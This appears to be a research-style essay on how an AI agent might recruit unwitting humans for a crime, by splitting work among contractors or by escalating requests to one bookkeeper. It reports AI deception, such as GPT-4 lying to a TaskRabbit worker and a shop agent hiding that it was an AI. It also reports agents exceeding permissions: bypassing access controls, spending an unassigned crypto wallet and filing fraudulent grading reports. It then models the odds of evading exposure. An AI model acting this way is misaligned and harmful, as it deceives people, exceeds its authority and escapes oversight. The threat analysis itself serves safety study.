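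| Operation Spiderweb | Compartmentalization | Nothing of the attack; one driver saw drones and accepted a cover story | About a month's delay, and one truck of five burned before its strike |
| Crimean Bridge bombing | Compartmentalization | Nothing, by their own account and the SBU's | None before the explosion |
| Project Maven | Compartmentalization | The labelling task, but not the client or the military purpose | Protests by Google employees who learned the purpose |
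| Premise | Compartmentalization | The task, but not the client and perhaps not what their phones collected | Press reports; one known user declined suspicious tasks |
| Killing of Kim Jong-nam | Both | That they were playing a prank, by their own account | None before the death; cameras then identified both women |

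## What AI systems can do now to hire and persuade people

People or states directed every case in that table. To use compartmentalization itself, an AI agent would have to find, instruct and pay strangers, which AI agents already do, though often clumsily. To use escalation, it would have to keep its influence over one person for weeks or months, and researchers know much less about how well AI agents can do that.

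### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known case of an AI hiring somebody comes from a safety test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Testers at ARC Evals, a group now called METR, were checking whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. During the test, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and told him it was a person with poor eyesight. ARC Evals' own account, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that people did much of the work, though many took the case to mean that an AI had decided by itself to hire and deceive someone.

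The prompt told GPT-4 to hire a human. It needed an account with a service that solves captchas for a fee, but it couldn't sign up because it couldn't read the captcha on the page. The testers also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed as it instructed and described the screen to it.

GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker and explained the job clearly. The worker opened the account within about 15 minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another captcha and proposed handing it to a second copy of itself, which could not have read the captcha either. A researcher replaced that idea with a better one, that the worker knew how to solve captchas. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved the captcha and then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was talking to a robot.

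GPT-4 then came up with a lie on its own. It reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, so it claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved one more captcha, and GPT-4 gave him five stars and a tip. By the time it returned to the login page, the captcha had expired.

In 2023, GPT-4 could write a job advertisement and improvise a cover story. The test is poor evidence that it could plan a project involving a human, because people decided to hire the worker and to go back to him. The test also included a very small escalation, which was the researcher's idea. After TaskRabbit had recorded the worker's paid hour, GPT-4 asked him for help with "one more thing", and he agreed at once.

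### A market for errands

RentAHuman, the marketplace where software can buy errands, opened in February 2026. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded the 303 jobs that were public on 20 February. Programs had posted 99 of them (32.7%) without anyone filling in a form on the website. Slightly fewer than half of the 99 were posted through a standard connection between AI models and outside tools, and the rest with a key that any software can use.

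A job posted programmatically may not come from an AI acting alone. The busiest account, which at one point called itself "Claude", posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. That is too fast for someone writing each one by hand, but a person could have written all 20 in advance and had a script post them. Conversely, an agent that used an ordinary web browser would count as a person in these figures. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound, which is fair for jobs posted by software of any kind, but not for jobs that AI agents chose themselves.

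The workers had even less information about who had posted the jobs. The site labelled the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 programmatic ones.

Two coders independently looked for jobs that could serve fraud or other abuse, and sorted them into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Jobs | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
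| Standing in for someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

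The $25 per worker that the paper highlights as the median price of such abuse is the median for all jobs on the site, and most kinds of abuse cost less. The number of abusive jobs is also uncertain, since the six classes add up to 35 but the count is 51 in a later test of simple screening rules.

Of the jobs on the site, the library calls come closest to version B. Seven jobs required workers to phone an organisation, note the answer and send it to an address that software would read. A worker making such a call knows as little about its purpose as the translator with the price list. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to harm the library, but the coders presumably included these jobs because the same arrangement could collect more sensitive facts.

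Very little of the advertised work seems to have been done. The typical job attracted 29 applications, yet posters had filled only about 0.8% of the places, though many jobs would have been unfilled anyway on a two-week-old site. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. Some posters may take the work without paying. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back, but one attempt isn't enough to tell how common that is.

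By the end of May the site was labelling some posters as agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings, almost all from RentAHuman. Posters were labelled "human" on 676, "agent" or "bot" on 72 and "other" on 31. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 display names, and outsiders can't verify any of the labels. These figures don't show that the share of jobs posted by AI fell from 33% to 9%, because Mehta and Deshkumar classified jobs by the channel they came through and YeckehZaare classified them by the poster's label.

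Posters asked for action in the physical world in nearly half of the listings, a photograph as proof in 37%, and evidence of the worker's identity in 31%. An organiser that can't see the work needs such proof, though each photograph also leaves a record of what the organiser asked for. Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. Of two smaller sites based on the same idea, one had four jobs in August and the other had none open.

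The situation was similar in the autumn. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) quotes the founder, Alexander Liteplo, as saying that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. An artist in Budapest had just paid somebody $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that said, not quite accurately, that an AI had hired them.

Another job, in Porto, paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, but somebody did it. The job may have been a joke or an art project, or it could equally have been a test of whether a stranger would follow an instruction, like the Iranian handler's request for a photograph of a cigarette packet. The worker had no way to tell. An organiser may not need a cover story if the task is odd but harmless.

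In early December 2026 RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles, up from 539,000 in February, and still invited users to let an AI agent choose the worker. A profile does not guarantee work. The reporter Reece Rogers spent two days offering himself for hire at $5 an hour and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One AI agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it put him off by sending ten messages in 24 hours, as well as an email.

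All these figures describe one young site, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from them until someone repeats the measurements elsewhere. They show that an agent can advertise cheaply to a large pool of people without saying that it is an AI, but they don't show an agent directing several workers towards one goal.

### Agents that employ staff

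Better evidence of an AI managing people comes from Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a safety start-up, signed the lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna advertised the jobs on an ordinary recruitment site, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that at a café Andon Labs also ran, an agent advertised for a barista, read the CVs, held the interviews and made the offers by itself.

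Luna sometimes did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

Luna was better at hiring than at managing, though it did try to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. It wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed everyone to ask if somebody could come in.

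An agent that can't keep a rota for a small shop would not keep forty contractors' jobs consistent. But newer models have since overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Luna runs on, and much of Luna's trouble was with memory, which an ordinary database could help with. The legal arrangement is likely to outlast these problems. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, so a human organisation is responsible for the contracts, just as agents need people for signatures and bank checks. One-off jobs paid through a site like RentAHuman don't require such an employer.

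### Persuasion in a single conversation

We can't tell from an AI's hiring or managing people whether it could lead the bookkeeper from request 1 to request 8. The closest experiments are about persuasion, and most measure people's opinions after one conversation.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises two large studies from 2025. In the first, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. The often-quoted 81.2% increase in the odds is the same result, since 0.644 divided by 0.356 is about 1.81. The second study, which covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, found that training and prompting a model to be persuasive mattered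 more than tailoring its arguments to the individual.

Escalation depends on people acting, whatever they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people. Some talked with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition or give money to charity, and these conversations had sizeable effects on what they did. But the researchers found no correlation between the size of the AI's effect on people's attitudes and its effect on their behaviour.

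Because that correlation is missing, the opinion studies are a poor guide to what the bookkeeper would do. The purchasing agent only has to get her to skip one countersignature, not convince her that countersignatures are pointless. A model that is mediocre at changing minds might still be good at this, or the reverse. Signing a petition and approving a payment alone are both quick, but only signing a petition is legal and rather admirable, so we can't assume the effect would be as large as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

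*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, counts how often a model uses manipulative cues and separately measures whether people change their beliefs or behaviour, compared with people who only read information cards. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The distinction matters for escalation because the eight emails to the bookkeeper would probably score very low on manipulative cues. Each is polite and short, and gives a reason that is usually true. A reader looking for guilt trips or false urgency would find little until the agent had most of what it needed.

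### Weeks and months with a chatbot

The experiment that comes closest to sustained hidden influence found that it hardly changed people's views. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. Everyone first used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion.

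At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary version had one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly about basic income, and this was highly persuasive. The researchers conclude that the hidden campaign failed because suitable conversations rarely came up. People were asking about other things, and a chatbot that kept bringing up basic income would have exposed the campaign.

The bookkeeper doesn't have that protection, because the agent's job is payments and nobody will find it odd if it brings them up every day. But the experiment is evidence against the more general fear that months of familiarity with a friendly chatbot make people easy to persuade on any subject.

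*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study, points the other way. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement, and four with a chatbot that had no such instructions. The first chatbot could make people either stricter or more lenient. The effects were large (0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations) and were even larger two weeks later. The participants didn't notice that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likeable.

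If this held for office rules, an agent could first make the bookkeeper more relaxed about paperwork in general and only then ask her to skip some. But the sample was small, at 53 people, and the growth of the effect over two weeks is surprising enough to need replication, since the effects of persuasion usually fade. People's views on how severely the act should be punished also didn't shift.

Long use of an AI may also weaken people's judgement, even if nobody instructs the AI to do this. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT over four weeks. The people who used it most were the most dependent on it. The study did not assign how much each person used it, so dependence may be a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

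In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not their own, or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users apparently sent Claude's draft messages word for word to partners or relatives. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly.

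That last finding matters most for escalation, because someone who is handing over her judgement may enjoy it and so have no reason to complain. But the researchers could see only the conversations, not what people did afterwards. The users were also asking for the guidance, and none of this shows a model steering anyone towards a goal of its own.

### A companion that agreed

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it replied that this was very wise. In October 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin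 in a psychiatric hospital.

Chail had his aim before he started using the chatbot, so his case doesn't support the claim that a chatbot can talk someone into violence, though people often cite it as proof. Earlier in 2021 he had applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, apparently to get near the royal family, and the judge found that his thoughts of killing came before his psychosis. He joined Replika only that December. The app went along with his aim, as it did with most things its users told it.

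The case shows that a person can spend weeks discussing a killing with an AI and meet steady approval. The approval may have hardened the man's resolve, though nobody can know what he would have done without it. Escalation would be much harder, because the AI would have to start with a person who has no such aim and bring her to it. Sarai's failure was almost the opposite, since it had no goal and simply agreed with the man, whereas the purchasing agent needs the bookkeeper's agreement to reach a goal of its own.

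### Taking orders from software

People seem somewhat more likely to resist an unethical request when it comes from a machine. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, who received unethical instructions from a supervisor described as either a person or an AI. Participants consistently followed the AI less, partly because they saw it as having less of a mind. The difference also depended on participants' characteristics, such as their age and how readily they usually complied without objecting. The result held in a final experiment with real money at stake.

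The bookkeeper's advantage is limited, because these instructions were recognisably unethical and hers don't become so until about request 5. She also knows she is dealing with software, but a worker on RentAHuman or an applicant to Luna's shop might not know that.

Advice may work differently from orders. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues tested advice in a die-rolling game where people could lie for money. Advice that encouraged lying made people more dishonest. The effect was the same whether a person or an AI had written the advice, and whether or not people were told which. The purchasing agent's emails are more like a colleague's suggestions than commands, so the resistance that Lanz and colleagues found may not help the bookkeeper much.

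### No known case of an AI escalating

There is no publicly known case of an AI leading a person through escalating requests towards an aim of its own. OpenAI's public list of its agents' misbehaviour, where such a case might appear, had 19 entries by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. A model that graded other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. In each of these incidents, the agent acted on computers and did not need a person's help.

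This absence is weaker evidence than it looks. A company can find an intrusion in its server logs, but the bookkeeper's eight emails would trigger no alarm because each would look like routine office correspondence. OpenAI took months to discover some of the incidents on its list, even though they happened on systems it could inspect. Still, agents now do much work alongside people, and if escalation by AI were common, somebody would probably have noticed an example.

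### Whether an AI could hide a plan without thinking about it

One objection to Krook's scenario, in which an AI recruits people for a crime without their knowledge, is that the AI could hardly deceive them without first reasoning about its criminal goal. On this view, agents that have broken things have usually done so because they were careless or misunderstood their surroundings, not because they had a careful plan, and a model from a law-abiding company would be unlikely to reason through an explicitly criminal plan.

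The objection holds for deliberate compartmentalization. To choose forty jobs so that no contractor can guess the purpose, an agent has to work out what each job would reveal, which requires having the purpose in mind.

But helpers can also end up ignorant because nobody bothered to tell them. Luna kept quiet about being an AI to attract better applicants. GPT-4 came up with its story about poor eyesight after only two short sentences of reasoning, and neither mentioned a harmful goal. An agent that needs a price list translated will send the translator only the price list, as most honest clients would. An agent might also escalate its requests without planning to, if it asks the bookkeeper for whatever it needs next.

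Influencing people may not require much explicit planning either. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared o3, an OpenAI model, with human persuaders who tried to get a partner to choose a particular policy. Planning theory of mind means working out what another person knows and wants in order to decide what to tell them. The paper concludes that models can persuade without it. One of its experiments kept only 184 of 413 trials after exclusions, so that experiment's results are suggestive at best.

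OpenAI's incidents also suggest that an agent may carry on after considering whether its action is wrong, whereas the objection assumes that it will stop. The agent that used the cryptocurrency wallet asked itself whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned" and spent it. The one that took the hospital data questioned several times whether its actions were ethical and carried on. The bookkeeper reasons in much the same way at request 6. OpenAI's agents left a written record of their doubts, which somebody could have read in time, but Forlini reports that OpenAI discovered the 26 June payment in September.

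A more practical objection is that few serious crimes are possible unless some of the people involved know what they are doing. Operation Spiderweb partly supports this. The five drivers may have known nothing about the plan, but Ukrainian agents who did know it rented the warehouses and hid the drones in the cabins. An AI with no knowing accomplice would have to find unwitting people to do that work too, and it is hard to think of a cover story for putting explosives in a roof.

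## Comparing the two strategies by cost, exposure and failure

To lead the bookkeeper on, the purchasing agent must judge how far she will go this month, remember what it told her months ago and notice when she becomes uneasy. She already knows how the firm's payments go through, so it can leave the practical side to her. With the forty contractors, it hardly needs to understand people, but it must plan well.

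The eight requests have to come one after another, so with three weeks between them, the last comes 21 weeks after the first. The contractors can all work in the same fortnight, so compartmentalization is probably faster unless the pieces need a lot of correcting. The bookkeeper's favours cost the agent nothing, while forty jobs at $25, the median price on RentAHuman, cost $1,000.

The agent can't easily buy the bookkeeper's authority to approve the firm's payments, and hiring more freelancers doesn't provide it. Even when contractors do everything else, the bookkeeper still has to approve the final payment.

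The bookkeeper's position also makes her hard to replace. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper on what people could still bargain for with an AI that doesn't care about them, concludes that people gain from being useful only if they offer something the AI can't get from somebody else. The paper is about humanity in general, but the result fits a single firm quite well. A typical job on RentAHuman drew 29 applications, so the AI can easily replace a translator who asks for more money or an explanation, while the bookkeeper may have only one colleague who can do her work.

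| | Escalation with the bookkeeper | Compartmentalization with forty contractors |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must do well | Keep one person's trust | Divide the work and recombine it |
| Time | Months | Possibly weeks |
| Money | Little or none | About $1,000 at $25 a job |
| Privileged access | Comes with the helper | Hard to hire |
| Replacing someone who refuses | Difficult | Easy for most jobs, hard for specialist ones |
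| What one defector can reveal | Every request since the first | One job and the client's account name |
| Likeliest failure | She refuses, or asks somebody | The pieces don't fit, or somebody connects them |

### The chance of finishing

Suppose the bookkeeper's chance of balking, meaning that she refuses or stops to ask somebody, rises over the eight requests as 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 16 and 20 percent. These figures are invented, and they rise more smoothly than the clusters of refusals in Milgram's data would suggest. The chance that she completes the series is the product of the chances that she goes along each time:

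0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.91 × 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.80 ≈ 0.47

If each of the forty contractors balks with probability b, the chance that none of them does is (1 − b)^40, which also equals 0.47 when b is about 1.9%. So for the two strategies to have the same chance that nobody balks, each contractor has to be about a tenth as likely to balk as the bookkeeper is at request 8. With forty contractors, that chance falls from 67% when b is 1% to 13% when b is 5%.

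But in this comparison, any refusal ends the project, which is roughly right for the bookkeeper but wrong for the contractors. If the agent can hire one substitute for each job, the project fails only when two people turn down the same job, and the chance of finishing rises from 47% to nearly 99%. On average, the agent would need less than one substitute in total.

Real online workers drop out far more often than 1.9% of the time. In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar paid people five cents to follow a link and do a second task, and only 73.8% finished even when the task was harmless. When workers were asked to copy credit card details, 62.1% did so if the card was obviously fake and 32.8% if it looked real. Many who quit the harmless version had presumably just lost interest in five cents. At a 73.8% completion rate,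 the chance that forty people all finish is about 1 in 190,000, but an agent that replaces dropouts needs only about 54 people to get forty who finish. An organiser who hires strangers has to plan for replacements anyway, so a few refusals on moral grounds make little difference.

Replacing people who refuse stops working when a job needs a specialist or someone with access. Suppose seven of the forty jobs need people the agent can't replace, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance of finishing falls to 48%, even if the other thirty-three jobs are certain to get done. The contractors therefore have an advantage over the bookkeeper mostly when someone else could do their work.

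The agent might get a second try at the firm too. Suppose the bookkeeper keeps quiet half the time when she refuses, and the firm has another bookkeeper just like her. If the two never discuss the requests, the agent's overall chance of success rises from 47% to about 60%, but the second attempt takes another five months.

Escalation may achieve part of its aim before it fails. On these figures, the agent has an 88% chance of getting past request 4, the first payment without a delivery note, and a 70% chance of getting past request 6. An organiser who needs only some of the money could stop there. With compartmentalization, thirty-nine of the forty fragments may be useless if the missing one is the address to which the firm sends its replies.

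### What a refusal gives away

The organiser loses one helper to a refusal but can lose the whole project to exposure. The bookkeeper has a 53% chance of refusing at some point, and in about three-quarters of those cases she refuses at request 5 or later, when she already has irregular approvals and the agent's emails as evidence. If she reports the matter in half the cases where she refuses, and nine in ten of her reports lead somebody to examine everything the agent has done, the project has a 24% chance of exposure.

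A contractor who balks has much less to report. In the earlier calculation with invented odds, a contractor who saw one fragment might put the chance that the project was harmful at only 1 in 2,000. Suppose one balking contractor in ten reports the job, and one report in twenty leads someone to look at the client's other jobs. If the client hires substitutes as needed, the chance of exposure is about 0.4%. So two projects with the same chance that nobody balks can differ sixtyfold in their chance of exposure.

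The follow-up rate matters most here. If every report led to the whole project, the contractors' figure would be about 7%, and if every contractor who balked also made a report, it would be 53%, more than twice the bookkeeper's. Compartmentalization therefore protects the organiser because nobody connects what the contractors say, not because they keep quiet.

What outsiders learn also doesn't grow evenly with the number of fragments they have. Lasecki and colleagues give the example of postcode, sex and date of birth, which each reveal very little but together are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Similarly, the purpose of a divided task may stay unclear after the first few contractors come forward and then become obvious with the next.

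The bookkeeper's own part in the payments may keep her from reporting them. Gambetta and Przepiorka, in *Sharing Compromising Information*, argue that people who break rules together can trust one another more if each holds damaging evidence about the other. By request 6 the agent has plenty of such evidence against her. But the argument requires that an informer can hide their own part from whoever would punish it, and here the same emails incriminate both of them. If the agent showed the owners her approvals, they would want to know who had asked for them. The agent's hold on her is therefore weaker than it looks, although she may not realize this if she is afraid of losing her job.

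### Grimes's model of how conspiracies leak

A common argument against large conspiracies is that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned the argument into a formula. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of giving it away in a year, deliberately or by accident, then the chance that it is out after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

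The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). With the agency's 30,000 staff as N and six years as t, p is about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same value, and a scandal over the FBI's forensic tests gives one sixty times higher. Grimes used the lowest value to favour the conspirators. Even so, a group that wants to keep the risk of a leak below 5% over five years can have no more than 2,521 members.

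The original formula went wrong when the number of conspirators changed. It multiplied the whole elapsed time by the current yearly risk, so the chance that a secret was already out could fall as the people who knew it died. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the science writer Martin Robbins objected that a conspiracy can't become secret again. Readers were arguing about the flaw on the journal's site by 1 February 2016, as PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) show. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, adds up the risk over time instead:

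L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

N(s) is the number of people who know the secret at time s. When that number is constant, the two formulas are identical, so Grimes's main results did not change.

The corrected formula still uses a yearly probability of a leak where it should use a yearly rate of leaks. Because a probability can't exceed 1, no group, however large, reaches a 95% chance of exposure in less than about three years. Grimes gives 3.17 years for exposure if 714,000 drug-company employees were hiding a cancer cure. With a rate of N × p leaks a year, the answer would be about one year. The difference is negligible for groups of a few thousand people or fewer.

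The data are a bigger weakness than the mathematics. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that an estimate based on three exposed conspiracies leaves out any that stayed secret, which would make p too high. Hagen also objects to using an institution's whole staff as N, which makes p too low. If only 300 people at the NSA understood PRISM, p is a hundred times larger. Nobody knows which error is bigger. Grimes continued to use whole workforces in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), which counts more than two million telecoms employees as parties to a supposed cover-up about 5G.

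Hagen's third objection is that one leak often exposes nothing. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported this and Congress got involved, but not much happened. Edward Snowden succeeded seven years later because he had proof. The bookkeeper has the emails, so she is closer to Snowden's position than any of the contractors are.

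N in the formula counts people who know the secret, as Grimes acknowledges, so the formula does not imply that a project with forty contractors leaks forty times as readily as a project with one. The philosopher M. Dentith, whose *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* Hagen draws on, notes that somebody can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. If all forty contractors are unwitting, N is zero, and the formula gives no chance of a leak, however long the project runs.

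That can't be right either, because Grimes set aside discovery by outsiders, which is how a bank or a freelance site would find the paper supplier. A helper who starts out unwitting may also find something out, as one of the Spiderweb drivers did when he saw the drones. The corrected formula could represent this by letting N start at zero and grow, but the value of p would still be wrong. Grimes estimated it from institutions whose staff had careers to protect and, at the NSA, a legal duty of secrecy. Someone who has just discovered that a client lied to them has no such reason to keep quiet, and the surviving Spiderweb drivers say they did not keep quiet.

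The formula works no better for the bookkeeper. If she counts as the one person who knows, it puts her chance of leaking at about 1 in 245,000 a year, but in the example she has a 53% chance of balking within five months. She never agreed to keep a secret, and until late in the series she doesn't think there is one.

### Using both strategies

An organiser can combine the two strategies, probably most usefully by having contractors do work that makes the bookkeeper's requests smaller. Requests 7 and 8 are the riskiest because the invoices are missing, and a contractor can design an invoice without knowing what it is for. If that removes the last two requests, the bookkeeper's chance of completing the remaining six is 70%, compared with 47% for all eight. She also has less evidence to show if she refuses, because the payments now have paperwork.

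The agent could instead escalate with one of the contractors. If the person who collects the post does it reliably, the agent could then ask her to forward parcels, to rent the address in her own name and finally to sign as the supplier's director. She can't reveal the other thirty-nine jobs, which limits the damage if she defects. But each new job gives her another fragment. On the odds used earlier, she should put the chance of harm at 1 in 80 after three independent fragments, and by the sixth she should think harm more likely than not. Escalation therefore gives her the information that compartmentalization kept from her. This didn't happen in the killing of Kim Jong-nam, because the two women's task looked the same every time.

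A third combination uses harmless fragments to look for people who would knowingly do more, much as Russian handlers may do when they escalate tasks and pay together. But testing people this way creates witnesses. Suppose two of the forty contractors would knowingly help and the other thirty-eight would not. The agent offers everyone a slightly dubious job, which each willing person has a 90% chance of accepting and each of the others a 20% chance. About nine people accept, most of whom would not knowingly help. After two more rounds with those who accepted, one or two people remain, and they are probably willing. By then about thirty-eight others have turned down something that looked wrong, and any of them could mention it to the site.

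For minor wrongdoing, the search is easier because many people are willing, as Lasecki and colleagues found in their later experiments. For something as serious as a killing, the willing share is surely much smaller, and those who refuse are much more likely to go to the police.

### Whether an AI would need either strategy

For petty crime, such as opening a few fake accounts, an AI could probably skip the cover story and pay people who will knowingly help. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* cites earlier studies in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk or solving captchas. On RentAHuman, 79 people applied for a job helping with one-time passcodes, and 35 applied to open verified accounts with a financial service for $150 each. Some applicants may have misunderstood what the client wanted, and those who understood may not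 have gone on to do the job.

Paying people who know the AI's purpose works less well when the AI needs one particular person. Many freelancers will open an account, but only one or two bookkeepers can approve this firm's payments. If the AI offers one of them a bribe and she refuses, it has revealed its purpose to her and may have nobody else to ask.

People who know also have to trust one another, and trust makes a group easier to expose. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, model criminals who can cooperate better by sharing information about themselves, at the risk that when the police catch one member, they also catch anyone that member can identify. In their simplest example, a link between two members is worth 1 to the organisation, and losing a member costs 2. Each member has a one-in-four chance of being caught independently. If Ann tells Bob who she is, the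 extra risk is that the police catch Bob when they would otherwise have missed Ann:

2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8

The link's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so the two should form it. When everybody's risk is similar, the best structure is either pairs who know nobody else or no links at all. When the risks differ enough, a better structure has the most exposed members give their information to the one or two the police are least likely to catch. According to Nick Crossley, real covert networks vary more than this trade-off would suggest because they form under very different conditions.

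The forty contractors don't need to trust one another. Each wants only payment, just as they would from an honest client. An organiser who uses unwitting helpers therefore avoids much of a gang's trade-off between cohesion and secrecy. A knowing accomplice can also threaten to report the AI unless it pays more. The AI can threaten her in return, since she has more to fear from prison than it does. But it then has to manage a frightened person who knows the purpose, which is harder than managing a translator who doesn't.

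The other version of the objection is that an AI could rely on machines. Krook notes that earlier research expected AI agents to do physical tasks only with advanced robotics, if at all. If such robots arrive, the need for helpers may be temporary. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* concludes that people lose their leverage once an AI no longer depends on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related result for AI systems that need people to restore them after failures. While that dependence is complete, the survival of those people limits the AI population's growth, but a sufficiently autonomous population can keep expanding while humans decline. Both papers model whole populations over long periods, so they don't show when a purchasing agent could do without a bookkeeper.

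An AI might not have to wait for robots before it could act without human help. OpenAI's agents have already got past access controls on their own, and an agent that could use the bookkeeper's login would not need to persuade her. But it would lose some protection, because a payment she approves for a reason she believes looks like ordinary business in the firm's records, while a login at three in the morning may not.

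## What the law says about helpers who did not know

Most serious crimes require both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Someone who does the act without the required state of mind is usually not guilty. The bookkeeper and the forty contractors all help take the firm's money, so their guilt depends mostly on their state of mind at the time.

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted for American states to use as a guide, grades these states of mind. A person acts purposely if she is trying to cause the harm, and knowingly if she is aware of the facts that make her act a crime. She is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she should have been aware of such a risk but was not. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness.

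A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the helper lacked the required state of mind, but it doesn't excuse her from the crime she thought she was committing. Under the Code, a courier who carries a bomb in the belief that the parcel contains stolen phones can expect a conviction no more serious than one for carrying stolen phones.

### The innocent agent

In an English case from the 1570s, John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry somebody else. Crofts (2013) quotes the original report in *The Poisoned Apple of Malice*. Saunders gave his sick wife a roasted apple poisoned with arsenic. She ate a little and passed the rest to their three-year-old daughter, Eleanor. Saunders remarked that apples were not good for small children, but he didn't take it away for fear of arousing suspicion. Eleanor died and his wife recovered. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his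 wife, who had handed over the poison, was not guilty "because ignorant".

Saunders never meant his wife to feed the apple to anyone, so he wasn't quite using her as a tool. The English case of Michael (1840) is closer to that. *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for lawyers from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, describes how a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, the boy's act counted as the mother's own, and she was guilty of murder.

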